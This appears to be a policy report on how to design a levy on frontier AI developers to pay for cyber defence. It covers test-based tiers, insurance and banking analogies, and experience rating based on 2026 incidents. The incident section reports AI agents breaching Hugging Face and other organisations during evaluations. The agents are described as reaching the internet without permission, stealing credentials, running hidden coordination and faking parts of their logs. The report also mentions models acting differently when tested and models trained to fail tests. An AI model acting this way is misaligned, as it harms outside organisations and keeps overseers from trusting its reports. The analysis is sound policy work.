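Results also depend on how thoroughly a model is tested. AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens for each task in its suite, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. In its simulated network attacks it allows up to 100 million, and it expects models would do better with more. Models also do better with more sophisticated software to run their tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best. It judged that this had probably made little difference, but under a levy a developer would have a financial reason to test less thoroughly. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

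Some models would be placed in the wrong tier by chance. AISI ran one simulated network attack ten times with each model, and Mythos Preview completed it six times and GPT-5.5 three times. Suppose the authority put a model in the higher tier if it succeeded at least five times out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 40% would have a 37% chance of being placed in the higher tier by mistake, and a model with a true rate of 60% would have a 17% chance of being placed in the lower one. With 100 attempts and the same 50% threshold, both chances would fall below 3%, but the testing would cost about ten times as much.

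The Mythos Preview that AISI tested was a newer version of a model it had already assessed. This version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. The authority would miss improvements like this if it retested only when a developer announced a new model.

### Would a charge discourage caution?

Developers often assign a level before they are sure a model has reached it. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it placed Astra at Critical, OpenAI announced that it could not rule that level out (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025 for the same reason, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). It says it has "conservatively treated"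 more recent models as having CB-1 capabilities.

This caution already means stricter safeguards, which take work and block some legitimate customers. A levy could make it far more expensive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model belongs in the higher tier. If its own classification set the charge, choosing the higher tier would cost it an extra $160 million a year, with a 70% chance that the payment was unnecessary. The developer would probably wait for proof, and might avoid running the tests that could provide it.

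The law could prevent this by letting only the authority's own tests trigger the higher charge. A developer could then adopt stricter safeguards early without raising its charge. Backdating the charge to the model's release would remove the benefit of delaying those tests.

Penalties for understating a model's tier would be a cruder solution. If the authority caught one understatement in four, it would need a penalty of $480 million on top of the unpaid $160 million to remove the expected gain. Such a penalty would be very harsh on a developer that had made an honest mistake with an unreliable test.

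The authority would also need its own definitions, because companies revise theirs. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Companies have good reasons to make such changes as they learn more, but they should not be able to change the definition that determines how much they owe.

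### A jump of $160 million

The annual contribution jumps from $40 million in the lower tier to $200 million in the higher one, which is known in tax design as a notch. A developer whose model only just reaches the higher tier would gain from spending up to $160 million a year to have it placed in the lower one.

Some of that spending could make people safer. For example, the developer could leave material about hacking out of the model's training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi attributes that model's relative weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training, which it did without a levy. But such a model would also be less useful for finding security flaws before attackers do. It might also be cheaper for the developer to train the model to fail the authority's tests, or to pay experts to dispute the results.

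With five tiers, and charges rising in equal steps from $40 million to $200 million, a developer would gain only $40 million by dropping one tier. But current tests do not reliably separate even two tiers at the top, so more models would probably end up in the wrong tier.

### Notches in soft drinks and banking

The UK's soft drinks levy shows how strongly companies can respond to a notch. Since April 2018, manufacturers and importers have paid a rate per litre that depends on the drink's sugar content. The original rates were 18p for drinks with 5g to 8g of sugar per 100ml and 24p for drinks with more. A company therefore owed 18p on a litre containing 51g of sugar and nothing on one containing 49g.

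Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, found that by February 2019 the share of eligible drinks above the 5g threshold was 33.8 percentage points lower than earlier trends implied. They found little sign of a similar effect among exempt fruit juices and milk drinks, which suggests the levy was responsible. The figures are based on products listed on supermarket websites rather than sales, so they don't show how much less sugar people drank.

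*Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* gives the distribution of fizzy drinks before and after the levy:

| Sugar per 100ml | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 8g or more | 71% | 18% |
| Between 5g and 8g | 13% | 19% |
| 5g or less | 16% | 63% |

The middle group hardly grew, probably because getting below 8g saved a manufacturer only 6p a litre, while getting below 5g saved a further 18p.

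The UK government acknowledges that many soft drinks companies cut sugar to just below the levy's threshold and stopped there. ICAEW's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) explains that a manufacturer has no further reason to cut sugar once it reaches that level. The government considered lowering the threshold to 4g but chose 4.5g, starting in January 2028. The Grocer found that 365 of the 1,855 product lines it checked had between 4g and 4.5g of sugar, so they would escape the charge.

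The levy's designers wanted this kind of avoidance. They gave companies two years to change their recipes before the charge began, and the UK government expects the lower threshold to prompt further cuts in sugar. A drink that gets below the threshold contains less of the harmful ingredient, whereas a model can get a lower test score without becoming less dangerous.

Banks have avoided notches in a less useful way. Under international rules, regulators score the largest banks by their importance to the financial system and sort the scores into ranges. A score from 130 to 229 requires extra capital (money from shareholders rather than lenders) equal to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and a score from 230 to 329 requires 1.5%. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets would therefore need $5 billion less capital if it lowered its score from 230 to 229.

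Much of a bank's score has depended on its year-end balance sheet. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that the largest banks cut back several activities at year-end, with larger cuts at banks that had more to gain. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed basing more of the score on averages over the year and replacing steps of half a percentage point with steps of a tenth.

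A developer could do something similar if the authority tested models only once a year. With tests every December, for example, the developer could release a more dangerous upgrade in January and pay the lower charge for most of the year. Daily charges based on the model's current tier would prevent this, as long as the authority knew when each upgrade took place.

### Before or after safeguards?

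The authority would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. OpenAI sets its levels by testing versions that rarely refuse, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A charge based on those results would not fall when a developer improved its safeguards, whereas one based on tests with the safeguards on would. But those test results could become outdated as soon as someone found a new way round the safeguards.

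OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the higher-tier charge were proportional to the share of requests that got through, it would be $17 million for a model with Astra's refusal rate and $82 million for one with Sol's. That discount for refusals would be too generous for costs that depend on what a model is able to do, because a determined attacker can keep trying and hospitals would still have to patch their systems.

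It would be safer to set the tier before safeguards and then give a limited discount for restrictions on access. Here is one possible set of charges:

| Widest access | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | $10m | $50m |
| Vetted customers | $20m | $100m |
| The public, with tested safeguards | $30m | $150m |
| The public, with weak safeguards or downloadable weights | $40m | $200m |

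Open-weight models get no discount because users can remove the safeguards. A model that only the developer's staff can use still incurs a charge, because someone could steal it or it could do damage during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

Astra would fall in the third row because OpenAI released it broadly but initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *Path to Astra*). Anthropic sells one set of weights in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. A single charge based on the widest access would put the pair in the third row too, if Fable's safeguards passed the authority's tests.

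Some products would be harder to classify. All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in code and suggest fixes, but they don't get direct access to the model. The authority would have to test whether a customer could use the product for other purposes. It should also avoid raising the charge as a developer vets more customers, because that would penalise the developer for giving hospital security teams the same tools that attackers may soon have.

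## How would a risk-rated premium for an AI developer be calculated?

A risk-rated premium would depend both on what a model can do and on how carefully its developer controls it. Like a fire insurer's quote, which reflects a building's materials and its sprinklers, it is a forward-looking estimate of the payer's expected losses:

contribution = exposure × expected loss per unit of exposure + loading

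Exposure is the amount of risky activity, such as the miles a haulage firm drives. The expected loss per unit is the chance of a loss multiplied by its likely size. Insurers usually estimate this expected loss from past claims. The loading is an extra amount in case the estimate is wrong or an extreme loss occurs.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that costs $2 billion. The exposure is one model for one year, and the expected loss is $20 million. An insurer covering the full $2 billion would need another $1.98 billion if the attack happened. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would add a loading of about $158 million to the premium, nearly eight times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated risks could hold less money against each one, but there are few frontier developers, and one attack method could hit thousands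 of organisations at once.

To set a levy for defence, the authority should estimate the defensive spending that each model makes necessary. Insurers count the damage from successful attacks, so a premium based on claims would have missed nearly all of the PHP patching. The authority could use its estimate to charge separately for a model's release and for each user, which a levy with a single base can't do.

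The loading matters less here because an authority that pays for planned defences does not need a reserve for claims. Under a cost-sharing levy, adding the same percentage to every developer's estimate would not change anyone's share.

### What US banks pay for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an American bank fails, has charged banks premiums based on their risk since 1993. For nearly 60 years before that, it charged every bank the same rate on its deposits, so cautious banks subsidised reckless ones. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to take risk into account.

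The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their supervisors' ratings, and cut the number to four in 2007. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) gives the rates and the share of banks that failed within five years. A basis point is 0.01%, or $100 per $1 million.

| | Safest banks | Riskiest banks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, 1993–1995 | 23 basis points | 31 basis points | 1.3 |
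| Failure rate, 1985–2000 | 0.77% | 28.84% | 37 |
| Rate, 2007–2008 | 5 basis points | 43 basis points | 8.6 |
| Failure rate, 2007–2012 | 0.51% | 60.60% | 119 |

The FDIC was good at ranking banks by risk but charged the riskiest far too little, partly on purpose. In 1993 it needed to rebuild its fund, and most of the money had to come from the healthy majority of banks. It also feared that a full premium would cause weak banks to fail. An AI authority could face the same problem with a loss-making start-up that had poor safeguards.

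Congress then made the premiums even less accurate. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-run banks while its fund was large enough, so about 95% of banks paid nothing. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks holding $262 billion in deposits had never paid a premium.

Until 2011, the FDIC charged premiums on domestic deposits, so a bank could lower its bill by borrowing from other sources, even if its failure would cost the FDIC just as much. The FDIC now charges premiums on total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank owes. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80% of the industry's assets but had paid only 70% of the premiums, and the new base raised their share to about 80%.

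The change also affected how banks funded themselves. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study in which US-chartered banks replaced some of their less stable borrowing with domestic deposits. The American branches of foreign banks, which the new base did not affect, did not do this. Other banking reforms took effect around the same time, but the comparison suggests that the new base contributed to the shift.

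### Calculating one bank's premium

The FDIC gives each large bank a score on which higher numbers mean more risk. The federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, converts a bank's average supervisory rating, C, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, into a score:

score = 25 + (20 ÷ 3) × (C² − 1)

A bank with an average rating of 2 therefore scores 45. This counts for 30% of its performance score. Its ability to withstand losses on loans and other assets counts for 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding counts for 20%. If it scores 69 and 60 on these, its performance score is 60. The FDIC multiplies that by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much it would lose if the bank failed. With a factor of 1, the total score, S, stays at 60. For scores between 30 and 90, the rate is:

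rate = lowest rate + (1.4245 × (S ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

Initial rates ranged from 3 to 30 basis points starting in 2016, and Regulatory Report records a uniform increase of 2 basis points from 2023, which made the range 5 to 32. Under the new range, the bank pays 12.3 basis points, or about $123 million a year on a base of $100 billion. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting the rates for large banks by 1 basis point, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

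The FDIC can adjust a score if the formula misses something. In 2020 a bank argued that the formula assumed excessive losses on its government-backed mortgages, and the FDIC took 5 points off its score. For the bank in the example, a 5-point reduction would save about $19 million a year. Few banks get an adjustment. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* shows that no more than five, up or down, were in force in any quarter from mid-2011 to the end of 2014.

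It is hard to know how well the large-bank scorecard works, because so few large banks have failed. The FDIC chose the scorecard's measures by how well they predicted its own experts' ranking of large banks at the end of 2009. For small banks, it could use data on hundreds of failures. The small-bank formula it adopted in 2016 would have scored 0.70 at predicting in 2006 which banks would fail, compared with 0.35 for the old formula, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the FDIC had fitted the new formula to data that included those failures, so the comparison overstates how well it predicts.

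Even with good risk scores, it may still be necessary to collect more money after a disaster. In March 2024 the FDIC estimated that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank a year earlier would cost $22.5 billion. It set out to recover $19.2 billion of that through a special charge on other banks.

### A formula that banks could not check

The EU's Single Resolution Fund, which helps deal with failing banks in the euro area, gives risk a smaller role than the FDIC does. A bank's basic contribution depends on its size, measured as its liabilities minus its own funds and insured deposits. The Single Resolution Board, which runs the fund, then multiplies this by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5. The riskiest bank therefore pays less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size, whereas under the FDIC's initial rates it could pay up to 6.4 times as much.

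The Board sets the risk factor by comparing banks with one another, so a bank can't check its bill without its competitors' confidential data. The German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg challenged its 2017 contribution on these grounds. The EU General Court annulled the contribution in 2020 and found parts of the underlying rules unlawful. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the rules and accepted that the Board had to protect business secrets. It still annulled the contribution because the Board could have explained it better. For example, the Board could have published anonymised data on the groups into which it sorted banks.

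Anonymised data can protect individual banks when there are thousands of them. If an AI authority published the highest and lowest of five developers' scores, it would reveal two exact scores, and people in the industry could probably guess whose they were. Scoring each developer against fixed standards would be better, because a developer could then work out its bill from its own data. The FDIC publishes a spreadsheet that lets banks do this.

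### How nuclear operators share a disaster

American nuclear operators pay most of their contribution only after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act: private insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The industry's share is now about $15 billion, because since late 2023 the owner of each of the roughly 95 large reactors in the scheme has owed up to $158 million per accident. Both figures exclude a 5% surcharge.

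The limit is the same for every large reactor, however well its owner runs it. A careful operator therefore can't reduce its share of the cost of another operator's accident, but it has a reason to monitor the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, although they also feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against them all.

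Like an AI superfund, this guarantee would pay out too late to fund defences, but it could be used alongside a levy to compensate victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a similar structure for AI would give insurers the confidence to enter the market. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits. That is a good reason to charge developers for the guarantee in advance.

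### Fees set by a survey of experts

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed requiring developers to pay the government a fee for each training run above a threshold of effective compute, with the government acting as insurer of last resort. Trout criticised the fees that nuclear operators had paid for a similar guarantee for depending only on a plant's maximum power, which meant that operators could not lower them by running an existing plant more safely.

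Under Trout's scheme, a government agency would estimate how much each kind of disaster would cost, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. If the agency put a disaster at $500 billion and the experts gave a training run a 0.1% chance of leading to it, the fee would be $500 million.

Developers would want to give low estimates, so Trout would pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say the risk is above 0.1%, but the experts' average prediction was 25%. That answer scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. Under certain assumptions, each expert does best by answering honestly if most others do.

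The payments would have to be enormous to outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

The survey's wording also affects the fee. Trout's sample question is about "an AI trained on compute x", so a fee based on the answers would fall if a developer trained a smaller model but not if it secured the model better, much like the nuclear fees. For the fee to reflect security, the survey would have to include separate questions about each developer.

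Trout also wants to spend the fees on safety research that developers choose together. The public top-up to their contributions would grow steeply with the number of contributors. If five developers gave $1 million each, a project could receive $25 million in total, while a single developer's $5 million would get no top-up. This might make models safer, but it would not pay to help hospitals patch their systems.

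### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests a scheme that needs no fund. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose a disaster costs $125 billion, Friedman's figure for Hurricane Katrina, and the developer responsible can pay $25 billion. Its three competitors, with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, would owe $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion.

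Developers would then have a strong reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. Friedman would normally make the responsible developer pay until its money ran out, so that it could not simply take risks with its competitors' money. The bill might still bankrupt a competitor that had done nothing wrong.

Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from measures such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue, citing the FDIC as a model. This formula is the scheme's weak point because these measures mostly reflect size. The FDIC's formula also includes supervisors' ratings and tests of how a bank would cope with stress. Without something similar, a developer that improved its safeguards would owe just as much as before. The scheme also depends on a court finding someone liable, which will be difficult when an attacker has used several models.

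### What insurers are willing to cover

The private insurance market is of little help in pricing frontier risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.3% of the Katrina figure. In November 2025, the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

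Insurers do sell cover for smaller failures that are easier to measure. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pay if a company's AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer can test a customer-service chatbot beforehand, count its mistakes and cap the payout. Insurers rarely publish their prices, and the price of covering a chatbot's wrong answers would be little help in estimating the cost of defending a hospital against a model that finds security flaws.

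*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on a standard list of conditions for insurable risks. These include random losses, a premium acceptable to both sides, and an insurer that can assess the risk and limit its largest possible loss. Catastrophic misuse does badly on most of these conditions because attackers choose their targets, there are hardly any past cases, and the worst losses have no obvious limit.

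Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the major developers should be required to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. A mutual with no rivals would not have to underprice risk to win customers, and it would have good reason to inspect its members. But its members would probably prefer lower premiums, and people outside the mutual bear most of the defensive burden. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

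### A scorecard for developers

An authority could adapt the bank scorecard by setting a standard charge based on capability tests, then adjusting it for how well the developer controls its models. For example, if the standard charge were $200 million and the authority multiplied it by 0.5 + (score ÷ 100), where 0 is the best possible score for control and 100 the worst, the developer would pay between $100 million and $300 million.

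| Factor | What the authority checks | Weight | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Whether banned or anonymous users can get in | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| Weight security | Whether outsiders or staff could steal the model | 20% | 70 | 30 |
| Tested safeguards | How often harmful requests succeed | 25% | 30 | 50 |
| Release policy | Whether defenders get access before the public | 20% | 40 | 40 |
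| Independent audit | Whether outsiders can see enough to verify the rest | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Total score | | | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Charge | | | $185m | $187m |

A developer that releases its weights should score 100 on the first four factors. Even with a perfect audit, it would then score 90 overall and pay $280 million. The authority should not also apply the access discounts from the earlier tier table, or it would count the same precautions twice.

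The weights in the table are invented, and a real authority would struggle to find better ones. With five developers and five factors, it could usually find weights that matched any five loss figures exactly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the weights were right. A developer's own incident record would help a little, but the worst incidents are too rare to determine the weights. The authority would have to rely on expert judgement, as the FDIC did for large banks, but with much less experience.

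That leaves plenty of room for lobbying. If developer A persuaded the authority to move 10 percentage points of the weighting from model-weight security to access controls, its charge would fall to $175 million and B's would rise to $193 million, even though neither company's risk had changed. Fixing the weightings for several years would limit this, though the authority would need to be able to change them if attackers found a new method.

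Another danger is box-ticking, where a developer could write an impressive security policy and hire a lenient auditor but change very little. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims. The authority should therefore score results where it can. It could try to open 200 accounts with false identities, or hire a team to try to steal a dummy file stored alongside the real weights.

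Using more raters would not necessarily make the scores more accurate. If ten raters each typically err by 20 points and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically err by about 6 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average will err by about 15 points, and 100 raters would reduce that only to 14. AI experts may well make similar mistakes, because they read the same company reports and use the same tests. Similarly, supervisors' ratings and credit ratings were often both slow to reflect problems at large banks during the financial crisis. Under a cost-sharing levy, an error that raised every score equally would do little harm. But if all the raters overestimated how well refusals stop attackers, developers that relied on refusals would pay too little and their competitors would pay too much.

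## Should past incidents raise a developer's contribution?

An authority could also adjust a levy through experience rating, which raises or lowers each payer's contribution based on its record of past incidents or claims. Car insurers do this when they charge a driver more after a crash. The method has long been used in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are hurt at work.

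### How workers' compensation does it

An American insurer first uses an employer's payroll and line of work to calculate its expected losses from injuries. Suppose injuries cost roofing firms an average of $4 for every $100 of payroll. A roofer that has paid its staff $10 million over three years then has expected losses of $400,000. If its actual claims came to $600,000, they were 1.5 times the expected amount.

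The insurer does not raise the premium by half, because some of the extra claims were probably bad luck. It gives the roofer's record a credibility weight, the share of the rating that rests on the payer's own record, and bases the rest on the industry average. With a weight of 0.4, the modification factor, the number by which the insurer multiplies the premium, is:

modification factor = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2

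The roofer therefore pays 20% more than an average firm of its size.

Insurers give much less weight to a small employer's injury record. If every worker has a 3% chance of injury each year, a firm with 10 workers will have no injuries in about 74% of years, so the insurer learns very little from a clean year. A firm with 1,000 workers would average 30 injuries a year, and if it had only 15, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

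The standard American formula also gives less weight to the part of each claim above a set amount, so ten small claims raise the factor more than one large claim for the same total. Frequent falls from ladders suggest that the ladders are unsafe, but whether a particular fall breaks a wrist or a neck is largely luck.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

Some of the best evidence that experience rating prevents harm concerns workplace deaths, which employers can hardly hide. In 1984, Ontario introduced experience rating in forestry and construction, where it had previously charged all firms in the same industry the same rate. Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, compared death rates before and after the change and estimated that it reduced deaths by about 40% in forestry and 25% in construction. These effects are large,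 but they come from two industries in one province, and other changes in the same years may have contributed.

For injuries in general, Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) reviewed the research and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces them. Most such studies count claims, which can fall because fewer people get hurt or because employers contest more claims. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) surveyed about 450 firms in Quebec and found that experience rating led them to put more effort into safety and also to manage claims more aggressively.

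Employers can leave many injuries unreported. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors with a good safety culture had left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, and those with a poor one had left out 81%. The worst firms' records can therefore be the least complete. The study did not test experience rating, so it can't show how much of the underreporting a higher premium would cause. Most American states now count a claim with only medical costs at 30% of its value, partly so that employers have less reason to pay the doctor themselves and report nothing.

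Most AI incidents so far resemble minor injuries in this respect, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them.

### The credibility formula

Actuaries have a standard formula for how much weight a record deserves:

rating = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × industry average

Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here Z is the credibility weight, n is the number of years of data, and K is the variance due to chance within a firm divided by the variance between firms' true rates. If firms' true rates differ a lot and chance matters little, K is small and the record counts heavily after a year or two.

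Suppose frontier developers average one serious incident a year, with a chance variance of 1 and a variance between firms of 0.25, so K is 4. A developer with three incidents in its first year has a Z of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and its rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. After five years at the same rate, Z is 5 ÷ 9 and the rating is 2.11.

| Years of data | Credibility weight | Rating with 3 incidents a year | Rating with none |
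|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.11 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.43 | 0.29 |

If the authority multiplied a standard charge of $100 million by the rating, the developer with three incidents would owe $140 million in the first year.

The result depends on the variance between firms, which nobody could estimate well from five or ten developers. The first-year rating would be 2.0 if the variance were 1 instead of 0.25, and about 1.1 if it were 0.05. The authority would in effect have to choose K, and developers with bad records would lobby for a high value.

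The formula also assumes that each firm has a steady underlying rate of incidents, so that last year's record is a good guide to next year's risk. That is reasonable for a roofer with the same crews and ladders, but a frontier developer replaces its models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. The developer may also tighten its controls after an incident, in which case the old record would overstate its risk. The industry average is also unlikely to stay at one. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

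One rough remedy is to give each year's record half the weight of the following year's. However long a developer had been operating, n would never exceed 2, Z would never exceed one-third, and a developer with three incidents every year would never be rated above 1.67. The industry average would have at least two-thirds of the weight in every rating, leaving experience rating with a fairly small role.

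### The record for 2026

Hugging Face itself discovered the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The programmer Simon Willison's timeline, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, shows that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers only on 20 July, when it asked for help in revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials. It said so publicly the next day.

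OpenAI could have known sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at the company had seen an agent using an improvised message board in May, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

Anthropic discovered its incidents itself, but only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, found three breaches of outside organisations by the next day, told those organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

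Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. But the press revealed another OpenAI case, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

An authority would have to establish which model was involved, who was directing it and whether a weaker model would have done as well before adding an attack on a public service, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, to a developer's record. When a company runs its own tests, the authority can find these facts in the company's logs. When a stranger runs an open-weight model, there may be no logs, so developers of open-weight models would tend to have cleaner records than they deserve.

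### How many incidents is that?

Anthropic's rating would depend on how incidents were counted. The company's review of 141,006 test runs found six affected runs across the three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An authority that counted organisations would record three incidents and rate Anthropic at 1.4 under the formula above. If it counted runs, it would record six incidents and the rating would be 2.0. If it treated a shared fault in the test set-up as one incident, the rating would be 1.0, which is average.

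The authority would also have to score severity, and money would be a poor measure because the direct losses were small. A simple scale could give 1 point for entering an outsider's system, 3 if the model also took credentials or confidential data, and 10 if it injured someone or interrupted an essential service. The Hugging Face breach would score 3, since OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, which would bring OpenAI's total to at least 5. Anthropic's three breaches would total at least 3. The difference between 3 and 10 points could be luck, as in the ladder example, so the top score should not be much higher than 10.

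A contractor was partly responsible for Anthropic's breaches. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, provided the test environments where they happened, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet but were misconfigured. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A levy should likewise count each incident fully against the developer. If the authority assigned half of each incident to a contractor that pays no levy, developers could reduce their incident counts by outsourcing their most dangerous tests. A developer that thinks its contractor is to blame can recover the money through their contract.

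The contractor also had no control over how the models behaved. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three Claude models involved each reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model that stops at that point is safer than one that carries on, and only the developer can train it to stop.

Even a perfect count of incidents would leave out most of the defensive burden. These incidents show how well developers contain their own models, which is worth charging for, and they capture risks from unreleased models that a levy on revenue or users misses. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that an internal research model was mainly responsible for that incident. But a count of them reveals little about what hospitals must spend on security because a model exists. The PHP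 flaws, for example, forced organisations around the world to patch their systems but added no incidents to any developer's record.

### What counts under New York's and California's laws

A levy could borrow an existing legal definition of an incident. California's frontier AI law (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define the term identically.

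The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
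- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The differences between the laws lie in how developers must report and what happens if they don't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares them:

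| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Report goes to | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes |

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and they thought the test had probably not been designed to provoke such behaviour. They doubted that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. METR's finding strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether the breach showed increased risk. According to Mission Local, an official from California's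 Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local adds that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either.

If a levy had used this definition, none of these events would have counted against the developers, so experience rating would not have changed anyone's share. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A better definition would count such conduct as an incident, and would certainly have included the Hugging Face breach.

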